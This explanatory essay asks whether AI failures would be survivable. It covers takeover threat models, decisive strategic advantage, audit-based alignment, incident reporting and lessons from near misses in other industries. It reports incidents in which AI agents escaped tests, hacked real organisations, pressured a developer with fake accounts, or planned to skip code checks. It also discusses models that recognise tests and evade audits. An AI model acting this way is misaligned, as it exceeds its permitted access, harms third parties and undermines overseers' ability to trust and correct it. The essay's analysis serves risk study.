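Extinction is the clearest example of an irreversible failure, but recovery could become impossible before the last person died. Survivors would need food, enough healthy adults, and the knowledge and tools to produce what they consume. The number of people needed depends on what else the disaster destroyed. A pandemic leaves farms and factories standing, whereas a nuclear winter could ruin harvests for years. Stix and colleagues give prolonged agricultural collapse after a nuclear war as an example of an existential catastrophe, but class a pandemic that kills up to 35% of humanity as bounded.

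Humanity can recover from that pandemic only if its cause goes away. Nobody was trying to kill the people who lived through the Black Death. In *AI 2027*, one of the four extinction scenarios that Stix and colleagues counted, an AI kills most people with biological weapons and then hunts down the survivors. Humanity could therefore recover from an accident but not from a continuing attack that initially killed the same number of people.

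AI has not caused deaths on anything like this scale, so the evidence comes from past disasters and from arguments about what future systems could do. Food reserves and scattered communities with their own supplies would help against most causes of mass death, but much less against an adversary trying to find everyone.

### Many moderate failures can add up

None of these routes requires a single enormous event. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, describes an "accumulative" risk in which AI gradually weakens economic and political structures until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. The trigger might be something a healthier society would have survived.

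Suppose that each AI failure does 10 units of damage, that people repair 2 units a month, and that a society collapses if its unrepaired damage reaches 100 units. If a failure happens every six months, people repair all the damage from each one before the next, and the society can continue indefinitely. If a failure happens every four months, 2 units remain unrepaired each time, and the society collapses at the 46th failure, fifteen years after the first. Every failure is equally severe, so the distribution of severity has no tail, and people would have to track the growing backlog of repairs to see the collapse coming.

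Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that countries should make resilience a core part of their AI strategy because damaging AI incidents may become a persistent feature of life. In the example, repairing 2.5 units of damage a month instead of 2 would prevent the collapse, even if all the same failures happened. A single failure that did 90 units of damage would look far worse than any of the 46, but people could repair the damage in under four years if nothing else went wrong.

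### How much time is left to correct course?

Stix and colleagues say society is in a "state of vulnerability" when an AI system has, or could obtain, enough ability and access to cause bounded or strict loss of control once something triggers it. The trigger could be misalignment, in which the system's goals differ from what people intended, or an ordinary malfunction. They expect economic and military competition to bring society into this state, and argue that most paths from there eventually lead to loss of control, because the risk returns whenever a system or its surroundings change.

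That conclusion also covers bounded failures, from which people recover, so it does not imply that an irreversible failure is inevitable. Stix and colleagues think people might keep the danger from materializing through testing, monitoring and limits on what AI systems can do.

The most extreme vulnerability is a decisive strategic advantage, the ability of one AI or a set of AIs to disempower all humans if it tried. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes four kinds, which leave people different amounts of time to respond.

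| Kind | What would disempower humans | Time to correct |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI agent acts without help from any other | Only before the agent acts |
| Coordinated | Several agents act together | Until they agree to act, if people can detect or block their communication |
| Short-term correlated | Several agents seek power within a short period, without coordinating | Perhaps days between one attempt and the next |
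| Long-term correlated | Several agents seek power over a long period, without coordinating | Perhaps months, which may be enough to contain one attempt before the next |

Carlsmith thinks people should try to prevent a unilateral advantage, and may be able to, by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist any single AI system. But this might require other AI agents, for example to defend computer networks or supervise a system that humans cannot follow. If those agents joined the system they were meant to restrain, they could have a coordinated advantage together. Blocking communication between agents would help, but it might be difficult if the agents were far more capable than the people watching them.

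It would not stop agents from acting at the same time for separate reasons. A war or natural disaster could simultaneously improve many agents' chances of seizing power, and one agent's visible attempt could prompt others to follow. If responders can contain two escaped systems a month, they could handle ten escapes spread evenly over a year, but not ten in one week. The long-term kind is therefore easier to avoid than the short-term kind, provided that people notice each attempt and fully regain control before the next.

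An AI may have a decisive strategic advantage without having used it. People might still remove its access or retrain it, so the advantage alone does not make the situation irreversible. But once the AI has it, people's survival depends on the AI's choices and no longer on limits to its abilities.

### What emergency planning exists?

Gruetzemacher divides catastrophic loss-of-control incidents into those where regaining control would be extremely costly and those where it would be impossible. Emergency responders can help only with the first kind. For the second, Gruetzemacher calls for immediate investment in resilience to restrict what an AI could attack.

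Planning for either kind is at an early stage. In a 2025 study for the research organisation RAND, Somani and colleagues found that governments and companies lacked a common framework for analysing loss of control and did not agree on its best warning signs. Detection relied mainly on developers' own tests and monitoring, and models may behave differently in tests than in use. No clear thresholds existed for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Containment might also fail if an AI system gained control of significant resources before anyone noticed. Somani and colleagues recommended agreed criteria for detection, regular exercises, protection for whistleblowers, and containment measures that developers prepare in advance.

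China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). California, New York and the European Union require companies to report AI incidents, but The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, points out that the US has no federal plan for when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold. RAND runs exercises called "Day After AGI", in which participants act as senior US national security officials and recommend a response to an AI crisis. Such exercises can reveal confusion about who has authority to act, but they can't show whether a technical shutdown would work.

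A failure that crossed borders would need an international response. Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, suggests adapting existing arrangements, because institutions can use them in a crisis without waiting for states to negotiate a treaty. For example, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis procedures to shocks caused by AI.

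The options become much worse once a hostile AI has spread around the world. 112.ua's *Rand Corporation on the AI disaster response plan*, a summary of reporting by Vox, describes RAND's analysis of three last resorts: using another AI to destroy the first, shutting down the internet, and setting off a nuclear explosion whose electromagnetic pulse would disable electronics. RAND researcher Michael Vermeer considers the world unprepared for such a case. A prolonged internet shutdown or a nuclear pulse could also disable the hospitals, payment systems and power grids that people would need to recover. Unless planners work out how those services would run without their networks, officials may hesitate to use a last resort until it is too late.

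## Why do some researchers expect early failures to be survivable?

Researchers who expect AI failures to stay survivable mostly don't rely on emergency plans. They expect people to find and fix the worst problems while the damage is still small. Their case combines four claims:

- AI failures come in many sizes, so people see mild ones before severe ones.
- AI systems behave badly before they are skilled enough to hide it.
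- Other people, institutions and machines limit the harm that any one AI system can do.
- People can fix the cause of one failure before a larger one happens.

People could survive even if some of these claims are false. If the rest of the world can contain any single AI system, people could survive a failure that came without warning. Otherwise, survival depends on how early the warnings come and how quickly people act on them.

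### Learning from failures of every size

Christiano expects researchers to get a lot of feedback from experiments and trial and error about which alignment methods work, so they can use ordinary research and development. Carlsmith adds that people can learn from any failure that leaves them alive. For example, they might catch an AI system attempting a takeover and study how it went about it.

People have also done some very hard things correctly the first time. Carlsmith's example is the moon landing, which succeeded because people first practised in safer settings that were similar enough to the real one. The crew of Apollo 10 flew a lunar lander to within about 15 kilometres of the surface two months before Apollo 11 landed.

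Some AI failures in 2026 gave researchers similar practice. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated computer network. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, and the model ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In one case, it used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer to approve malicious code.

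Researchers can study a failure this frequent by repeating the test and changing one condition at a time. Rare failures are much harder to study this way. If the model had misbehaved in one run in 1,000, researchers would have had only a 4% chance of seeing it in 43 runs.

Yudkowsky's counterexample to the moon landing is Mars Observer, a probe that NASA lost. NASA had experience with earlier probes and could test equipment in a vacuum chamber. But Mars Observer was probably lost because fuel and oxidiser vapour built up during eleven months of weightlessness and exploded when the engine restarted. A test on Earth could not have fully reproduced those conditions.

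Lessons from small AI failures may not hold for stronger systems. If the distribution of failure severity has a very heavy tail, there may also be only a few close calls to learn from.

### Clumsy deception before skilled deception

The AI safety researcher Sam Marks suggested, in a comment on Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky, that AI systems may try to deceive people before they can do it competently, which would give developers some chances to correct them. To hide its aims reliably, a system would have to recognise when people were watching, behave well whenever they were, and keep its plans out of any reasoning people could read. A system that had a motive to deceive but lacked one of these skills would probably get caught.

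The record so far, including METR's list of incidents, fits this expectation. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, an essay on alignment strategy, reported essentially no naturally occurring misalignment that thorough testing before release clearly could not have caught.

But the record can't include deception that nobody noticed, and people can miss misbehaviour even when an AI system doesn't try to hide it. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic had found the cases by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts. According to its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that search missed a fourth case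 from January, which the company found only in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe.

Better behaviour in tests is hard to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagreed about why newer models behaved better. The improvement could be due to better training, or to the newer models more often recognising that they were in a test.

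Marks's suggestion also depends on the order in which motives and skills develop. A model might become good at deception through harmless tasks, such as writing fiction or playing negotiation games, and might learn from researchers' papers how they test AI. If it acquired a motive to deceive only later, its first serious attempt could already be competent.

### AI as a normal technology

An AI system that misbehaves may do little damage if society can resist it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue this in detail in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades while people remained in control.

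These researchers distinguish progress in AI methods, which can be sudden, from the slower work of building products and getting people to adopt them. They think most benefits and risks come from adoption. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity, because owners first had to redesign buildings and jobs around it.

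Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where errors are dangerous. One of their examples is a sepsis detection tool from the health software company Epic. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool had learned to rely partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, information that isn't available when a warning would be useful.

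These researchers think companies should have the main responsibility for preventing accidents. They expect market pressure to provide much of the incentive, with regulation filling the gaps. For example, Waymo, which has a reputation for caution, leads in self-driving cars, while its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence and fell behind. Companies can also adopt precautions from other fields, such as giving a system only the access it needs, making its actions reversible, and installing circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a safety limit.

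Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that this might not be enough if competition led companies to neglect safety, or if one company became so large that its failure harmed everyone. For example, an AI agent that controlled almost every consumer device could destroy data on a catastrophic scale. They also exclude military AI from their analysis.

They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero and that research might settle the question. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth before further measurements resolved the uncertainty. They argue that organisations would test an AI system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. If a robot stole paper clips because it was told to fetch them as quickly as possible, its owner would shut it down long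 before letting it run a factory.

That test removes systems that fail openly, but a system that behaved well until it had more power could pass. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem. They point out that developers can examine a model's internal workings, that AI can help detect deception, and that defences such as secure infrastructure do not depend on the model's honesty. Their argument is strongest while people and their tools can still understand what the model is doing.

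The 2026 incidents are harder to reconcile with the view that risk comes mainly from adoption. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during internal tests at OpenAI, so slow adoption by customers gave no protection. The damage was limited, but it happened at the stage Narayanan and Kapoor consider less important.

They favor resilience, which means preparing to limit harm from many possible causes. It includes stronger cybersecurity, early warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. They oppose most nonproliferation policies, which restrict who can obtain powerful AI. Such restrictions would be hard to enforce because the necessary knowledge is widespread and costs keep falling. They would also leave more businesses dependent on a few models, so a single flaw could expose them all, as flaws in Microsoft Windows did in the 2000s.

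These researchers accept that some of their proposals, such as publishing models for anyone to use, could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend pursuing these proposals cautiously and being ready to change course. But nobody can recall a published model, and resilience helps only if a failure is not too severe to recover from.

### Unreliable agents make poor conspirators

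Current AI agents may also be too unreliable to carry out a long and dangerous plan. Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, argues that the gap between agents' capabilities and their reliability protects people from a sudden AI takeover for now, but won't last forever.

Suppose a takeover needed 100 steps and one mistake would expose it. An agent that completed each step correctly 95% of the time would succeed in 0.6% of attempts. At 99% per step, it would succeed in 37% of attempts, and at 99.9%, in 90%. A fairly small improvement in reliability could therefore remove most of the protection that an agent's mistakes provide. An agent that could notice and repair its own mistakes could succeed as often with less reliability at each step.

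Self-driving cars show what graded deployment can achieve. Waymo began with safety drivers in a part of suburban Phoenix that had new roads and good weather. It spent over a decade on development before it opened its driverless service to the public. By June 2026, its cars had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same roads. Skorburg contrasts this with agents built on language models, which companies release while the agents' reliability lags far behind their abilities.

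### Can fixes keep up?

Learning from failures helps only if people can fix a fault before AI systems can do much more damage with it. Developers and testers made changes after the incidents of 2026. AISI no longer enables internet access by default in its hacking tests. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that both OpenAI and Anthropic slowed their reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results.

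*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) dates the first escapes inside OpenAI to May, large waves of online activity to June, and attacks on other companies to July. OpenAI disclosed the problem at the end of July. By this account, the failures grew more serious for about two months before outsiders could learn from them.

Such delays matter more when AI progresses faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes its findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reporting that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If developers need six months to find and fix a fault, models improving at twice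 the earlier rate will gain as much ability in that time as they used to gain in a year.

AI could also speed up the fixes. It can already help find software flaws and review transcripts, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to strengthen defences in many fields. But a fix has to reach the systems that need it, and companies and governments have to act on what they learn. Cotra warns that nobody can confidently limit the risk even a few months ahead, because AI that improves itself might suddenly become powerful enough to overthrow states.

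### OpenAI's iterative deployment

OpenAI releases a series of increasingly capable models so that people can adapt to each one and the company can learn from its use before releasing the next. It has long called this approach iterative deployment. Large numbers of users can find faults that a small group of testers missed, and smaller increases in capability between models should keep those faults from causing too much harm.

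OpenAI now applies the same idea to regulation. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* recommends that governments agree on safeguards now and then keep "learning from experience, and strengthening rules as capabilities evolve".

The stages begin inside the company, well before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes keeping models in isolated computing environments during research, then testing their alignment and monitoring them closely when staff start to use them. Safeguards for public release come last and cover misuse and misalignment. Lessons from customers alone would have come too late for the Hugging Face attack.

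OpenAI has also moved away from relying on trial and error alone. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally, this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI acknowledges that such arguments are hard to make rigorous for AI because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. The same difficulty weakens iterative deployment, since experience with one model may not reveal the faults of the next.

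In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argued for continuing to build smarter AI but limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. That limit makes sense only if some failures might be too severe to learn from.

### Anthropic's bumpers

*Putting up Bumpers* proposes a way to use trial and error on alignment itself. The name comes from the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutters. The proposal is for early AGI systems with roughly the abilities of human experts, and it assumes that researchers won't understand alignment well enough in time to get it right by theory. It has seven steps:

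1. Start with a model that has learned from a large body of data but has no further training in how to behave.
2. Train it to be helpful, honest and harmless.
3. Audit it several times during this training, with many different methods.
4. If an audit finds signs of misalignment, look for the cause.
5. Rewind the training as far as necessary, change what seems to have caused the problem, and train again.
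6. Repeat until the model appears well aligned, or change plans if the attempts keep failing in the same way.
7. Release the model gradually, keep monitoring it, and return to step 4 if serious warning signs appear.

The audits include attempts to provoke bad behaviour and studies of the model's internal workings. In a limited early example, Anthropic found that partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 were cheating on coding tasks and partly corrected this by adjusting the training.

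No single audit is reliable enough, so the plan depends on about half a dozen that fail for different reasons. If each of six independent audits missed 30% of misaligned models, only about one such model in 1,400 would pass them all. But if 5% of misaligned models recognised every audit and behaved well throughout, at least one in 20 would pass.

Repeated attempts create a further problem. Let *q* be the chance that an attempt at training produces a misaligned model, and *m* the chance that the audits miss it. If every attempt is independent and aligned models always pass, the chance that the first model to pass is misaligned is

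*qm* / (*qm* + 1 − *q*)

| Attempts that produce a misaligned model | Misaligned models that the audits miss | Average attempts until one passes | Chance that the passing model is misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 2 | 1% |
| 50% | 10% | 2 | 9% |
| 99% | 1% | 50 | 50% |
| 99% | 10% | 9 | 91% |

The same audits can therefore give strong reassurance if alignment is fairly easy but very little if it is hard. A long series of failed attempts is a reason to distrust the model that finally passes.

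In practice, the attempts are not independent, because developers use the results of each audit to change the next round of training. Those changes might remove the misalignment, or they might remove only the signs of it that the audits detect, in which case *m* would rise with each round. Anthropic suggests that excellent and varied audits might remain effective through thousands of rounds, but that with only two or three audits, even a handful of rounds could lead to failure.

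The essay predicts that its assumptions will start to fail once AI systems become much better than humans at reasoning. Existing alignment methods might stop working, and a system could evade audits in ways no human tester had imagined. Anthropic hopes that early AGI systems will by then be doing much of the safety research. This plan depends on the bumpers having already worked, because a misaligned system could sabotage its research.

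### Why METR judged the current risk to be low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) combines several of these arguments. It claims that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that known misalignment is unlikely to do much harm, and that undetected severe misalignment is very unlikely to affect a model's behaviour in general. It also claims that safeguards would probably prevent several kinds of misalignment from causing a catastrophe.

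In October, METR's researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in the models of July 2026 was probably low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

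The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact it but made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions during the company's review.

Their judgement supports the view that people can survive failures by current models. A model that lacks the skill to carry out a catastrophe can't cause one deliberately, even if it is misaligned and poorly monitored. But developers are working to make models more capable, and Anthropic lists as a limitation of its assessment that capabilities and behaviour might change suddenly with scale.

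The protection that comes from AI's limited capabilities may already be weakening. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Later that month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure. People could therefore lose this protection without knowing exactly when, and would then have to rely on the alignment training and safeguards that METR's reviewers trusted less.

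## Do people and institutions learn from near misses?

As long as AI models are too weak to cause a catastrophe, people have time to learn from their failures. Someone has to notice each near miss, report it to people who can act, find out why it happened, fix the cause, and keep the fix in place after people stop worrying. All five steps have to succeed, so if each works 80% of the time, independently of the others, only about a third of near misses lead to a lasting fix.

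The chance of eventual ruin depends heavily on how often people learn from near misses. For a Pareto tail with α = 1, it is 19% if people halve the danger after every near miss, and about 45% if they do so after only a third of them.

### Near misses that look like successes

After a near miss, people tend to give more weight to the fact that nothing terrible happened than to what went wrong. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, tested this on students and on NASA employees and contractors. Participants rated a project manager whose decisions had ended in success, in failure, or in a near miss that only luck had kept from failure. The ratings were similar for the near miss and the success, and significantly different for the failure.

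In further experiments, Dillon and Tinsley found that people who knew about near misses chose the riskier option more often, because they felt less at risk. In one experiment, every participant saw the same data on past failures, but only one group read an extra paragraph about near misses. In another, students planned a vehicle's operations day by day, using estimates of possible wheel damage, and received payoffs for their results.

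Some of this could be rational, since surviving is weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose a machine is equally likely to be sound, with a 1% chance of disaster per run, or faulty, with a 20% chance. A sound machine has a near miss in 5% of runs and a faulty one in 40%. The chance of disaster on the first run is 10.5%. Someone who hears only that no disaster happened should lower the estimate for the next run to 9.5%, while someone who hears that it was a near miss should raise it to 18%. Dillon and Tinsley considered whether their participants were updating this way, and concluded that people felt safer without necessarily thinking that failure had become less probable.

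How people interpret a near miss can change how they respond to it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin found that people took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, according to the abstract quoted in Schneier's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015). In *Interpreting Near Misses*, the risk consultant Peter Sandman gives the example of nurses who often break infection-control rules without infecting anyone. Many conclude that breaking the rules does little harm, a belief that becomes deadly when the infection is Ebola. People who get used to harmless lapses by weak AI agents could make the same mistake with stronger agents.

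The space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003 after a piece of foam damaged its wing during launch, killing all seven crew. Foam had come loose on at least seven earlier launches without destroying a shuttle, according to ScienceBlog's *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*. The article describes a study in which NASA staff recognised more near misses when leaders stressed a project's importance and put safety ahead of goals such as efficiency. Tinsley has since written that near misses precede many, if not most, man-made disasters. But investigators search hardest for near misses after a disaster, so this pattern doesn't show how often near misses lead to disasters.

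### Do fewer small accidents mean fewer large ones?

In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, reported that for every accident that caused a major injury, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. This ratio shaped workplace safety for decades. Safety managers drew it as a triangle, and many concluded that fewer small accidents at the base would mean proportionally fewer deaths at the top.

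That follows only if small and large accidents have the same causes. Suppose a factory has 1,000 minor injuries a year, 950 from slips and cuts and 50 from chemical leaks. A slip or cut has a one in 10,000 chance of being fatal instead of minor, and a leak has a one in 50 chance. If managers halve slips and cuts, total injuries fall by almost half, but expected deaths fall by only about 4%.

An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005 killed 15 people and injured about 180. An independent panel led by former US secretary of state James Baker found that BP had mistaken its improving rate of personal injuries for evidence that its industrial processes were safe. Managers could learn little about the risk of an explosion from a drop in injuries such as falls and cuts.

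AI developers could make the same mistake. Wang's tests of language models found that severe factual errors were more often fabrications, while mild ones were mostly failures of recall. A company could halve its chatbot's wrong answers and do nothing about agents that evade monitoring. The triangle is more useful within one type of failure. A few agents that harmlessly escape test environments may therefore be better evidence about a dangerous escape than thousands of wrong answers.

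### How aviation and anaesthesia became safer

Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers in the United States have been able to report safety problems confidentially to NASA. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines, handed the system to NASA because people are more willing to admit mistakes to an agency that can't punish them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026), a study of nine industries, calls this the gold standard for voluntary reporting to a non-regulatory agency. NASA can guarantee anonymity and offer some protection from liability.

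Researchers have found that few reporting systems work well for both learning and punishment, since the threat of a fine discourages the people who know most from speaking up. Aviation has separate bodies for the two. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes but has no regulatory power, and outside experts can take part in its investigations.

Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses*, put the risk on US airlines at 0.003 deaths per 100 million passengers. With about 800 million passengers a year, that would be one death in roughly 40 years. The figure shows how good the safety record had become, but luck probably contributed to it.

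Airlines learn more consistently from accidents than from near misses. A study by Madsen and colleagues found that airlines improved their safety after their own and other airlines' accidents, but made changes after near misses only when there were obvious signs of major risk, as The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (2016) reports. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB then found 15,214 occasions in just over three years when an airliner and a helicopter near the airport had passed within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. The data existed before the collision, but nobody had acted on the pattern in time.

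Anaesthetists improved their practice by pooling records of rare disasters. In the mid-1980s the American Society of Anesthesiologists began to collect closed malpractice claims from insurers, because no single hospital saw enough serious accidents to find a pattern. Of the first 1,541 claims, 522 involved breathing problems, and 85% of those patients died or suffered brain damage. In some cases, the anaesthetist had put the breathing tube into the oesophagus instead of the windpipe. By the early 1990s the society's standards called for monitoring blood oxygen and checking for carbon dioxide in the patient's breath, which shows whether the tube is in the windpipe.

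In 1999 the US Institute of Medicine reported that deaths from anaesthesia had fallen from about one in 5,000 cases in the early 1980s to about one in 200,000 or 300,000. The anaesthetist Robert Lagasse disputed this in 2002 and estimated the rate at about one in 13,000. Drugs and training also improved over the period, so any fall in deaths can't be attributed entirely to the claims project.

In many of the breathing cases, reviewers could tell that a patient had received too little oxygen but not exactly why. The monitors still helped, because they warned the anaesthetist in time to act. AI developers may also be able to prevent some harm without understanding its cause, if their monitoring detects the problem early and the system doesn't learn to evade it. Anaesthetists don't face that second difficulty, because a patient's body doesn't learn to evade the monitors.

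### Why AI failures are harder to explain

After a fire killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts in 1967, NASA's engineers traced the probable cause to a wire whose insulation had worn away near a leaky coolant pipe. Pure oxygen and flammable materials in the cabin had made the fire worse. NASA changed the spacecraft, and six of its seven later attempts to land on the Moon succeeded. In *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares use this example to argue that engineers can learn from a disaster only if they already understand their machine well.

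They contrast this with AI developers, who "grow" a model through training rather than design its parts. When a model misbehaves, its developer usually retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong inside. Their example is sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to flatter and agree with users. It was still a problem in August 2025, months after prominent cases in which it had contributed to psychosis and suicide.

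The contrast was probably overstated by 2026. Investigators can read an agent's transcripts, rerun the same test and change one condition at a time, which nobody can do with a crashed airliner. Agents also often write out their reasoning, and in one OpenAI test this revealed an agent's plan to cheat by skipping checks on its code. These methods can show which network setting let an agent out, but they are much less reliable at showing why the agent chose to leave or whether a better-trained model would choose differently.

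A fix to an AI model may also not last. Developers replace models within months, and each new round of training can bring back an old fault or produce a new one with the same effect. An airliner design, by contrast, can stay in service for decades, so the same repair protects many flights.

AI also lacks aviation's ways of collecting and sharing evidence. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* describes a closed meeting of 36 experts in December 2025, where participants said that incidents become known mainly through journalism, social media and lawsuits. Investigators often can't tell which AI system was involved or how a customer had modified it. The developer knows how the model works and the customer sees what it does, but confidentiality clauses typically stop them from sharing their data.

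Wei and Heim point out that the volunteer-run AI incident databases often lack the information people need to improve safety, and that eight of the nine industries they examine have other reporting systems. Even complete records may not help if the wrong people have them. The London School of Economics' *Special Issue on Close Calls* (2010) notes that undertakers can sometimes spot an unusual pattern of deaths before government departments do.

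### Will a warning shot change anyone's mind?

Engineers can learn from a failure that few people have heard of, but governments usually need public pressure before they impose costly limits. Some people who worry about AI therefore hope that a small disaster will create that pressure. Some campaigners for a pause in AI development compare this hope to waiting for the cavalry. They argue that people see an event as a warning only if they already have some idea of what it would mean.

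In one hypothetical case, a misaligned AI that controls intensive-care machines kills several thousand patients. The first hospital might blame a power failure and the second a faulty update, while some families suspect murder. By the time investigators find the true cause, many people have settled on another explanation or lost interest, and a similar failure would no longer be newsworthy.

Smaller events can make people less worried, as Dillon and Tinsley found in their experiments, and this can happen across a whole society. A warning shot does little damage by definition, so a sceptic can cite it as evidence that the danger is exaggerated. When an early chatbot threatened its users in 2023, many people found it funny because it couldn't carry out the threats.

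An event leads to limits on AI only if it comes early enough and people find it shocking, unexpected and clearly linked to AI. They also have to want less AI as a result, and a workable policy has to be ready. The amount of damage doesn't reliably predict the reaction. A cyberattack in 2015 cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours but made little lasting impression outside the security field. The 2021 attack on the American company Colonial Pipeline never reached the pipeline's controls, but the company stopped pumping, and drivers queued for petrol across the region it supplied.

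Several imagined AI disasters would meet only some of these conditions.

| Event | Why it would get attention | Why it might not lead to limits on AI |
|---|---|---|
| A pandemic that someone created with AI's help | Sudden and deadly | Its origin might stay uncertain, and people would want AI to help find a vaccine |
| An AI-assisted attack on power or fuel supplies | It disrupts daily life | People already expect such attacks and may demand better AI for defence |
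| Armed robots sent against a crowd | Frightening pictures | People may blame the police or the manufacturer, or may have got used to such machines |
| AI-written software that lets one drone beat ten | It alarms defence officials | Governments may want the technology for themselves |

Yudkowsky and Soares give another reason for doubt. They expect a superintelligent AI to succeed at its first serious attempt, so any warning shot would have to come from a much weaker system. If a terrorist used such a system to make a biological weapon, AI companies could respond by arguing for more capable AI, which would recognise and refuse the request.

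Yudkowsky and Soares cite COVID-19 as a precedent. Experts disagree about whether the pandemic began with a laboratory accident. The possibility alone might have been enough for governments to ban the riskiest research on viruses, but in August 2025 such research was still largely unrestricted around the world, although the United States seemed inclined to stop funding it. They contrast this with the attacks of September 2001, after which the US government overthrew the government of Iraq, which was largely unrelated to the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. They conclude that a warning mostly helps people who already have a plan.

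The idea that governments respond to a warning only when somebody is prepared for it is plausible, but hard to test. If governments ignore a warning, Yudkowsky and Soares can say that nobody was prepared, and if governments respond, they can say that somebody was. Preparation also doesn't ensure the right response, as their own example of Iraq illustrates.

### How developers responded in 2026

OpenAI was slow to notice that its models had escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that there had been earlier signs of trouble. The consulting company SmarterX, citing Reuters, wrote that OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own agent was responsible. Hugging Face had trouble investigating because the safeguards on the first commercial AI models it tried blocked the analysis, so it used an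 openly available Chinese model instead.

The response was much stronger once the cause was clear. OpenAI said it was reinforcing its safeguards (FBC News, *OpenAI AI agent escapes test, hacks Hugging Face platform*, 2026), and it later slowed its model development. On 26 August, OpenAI and two independent research firms published technical reports on the incident, although some matters remained undisclosed (Forlini, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026).

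Developers therefore learned, but mainly after a model had attacked a real company. Earlier signs had not led to changes as large, much as airlines tend to act on a near miss only when the danger is obvious. It is too early to know whether the precautions will last once companies are again under pressure to release models quickly.

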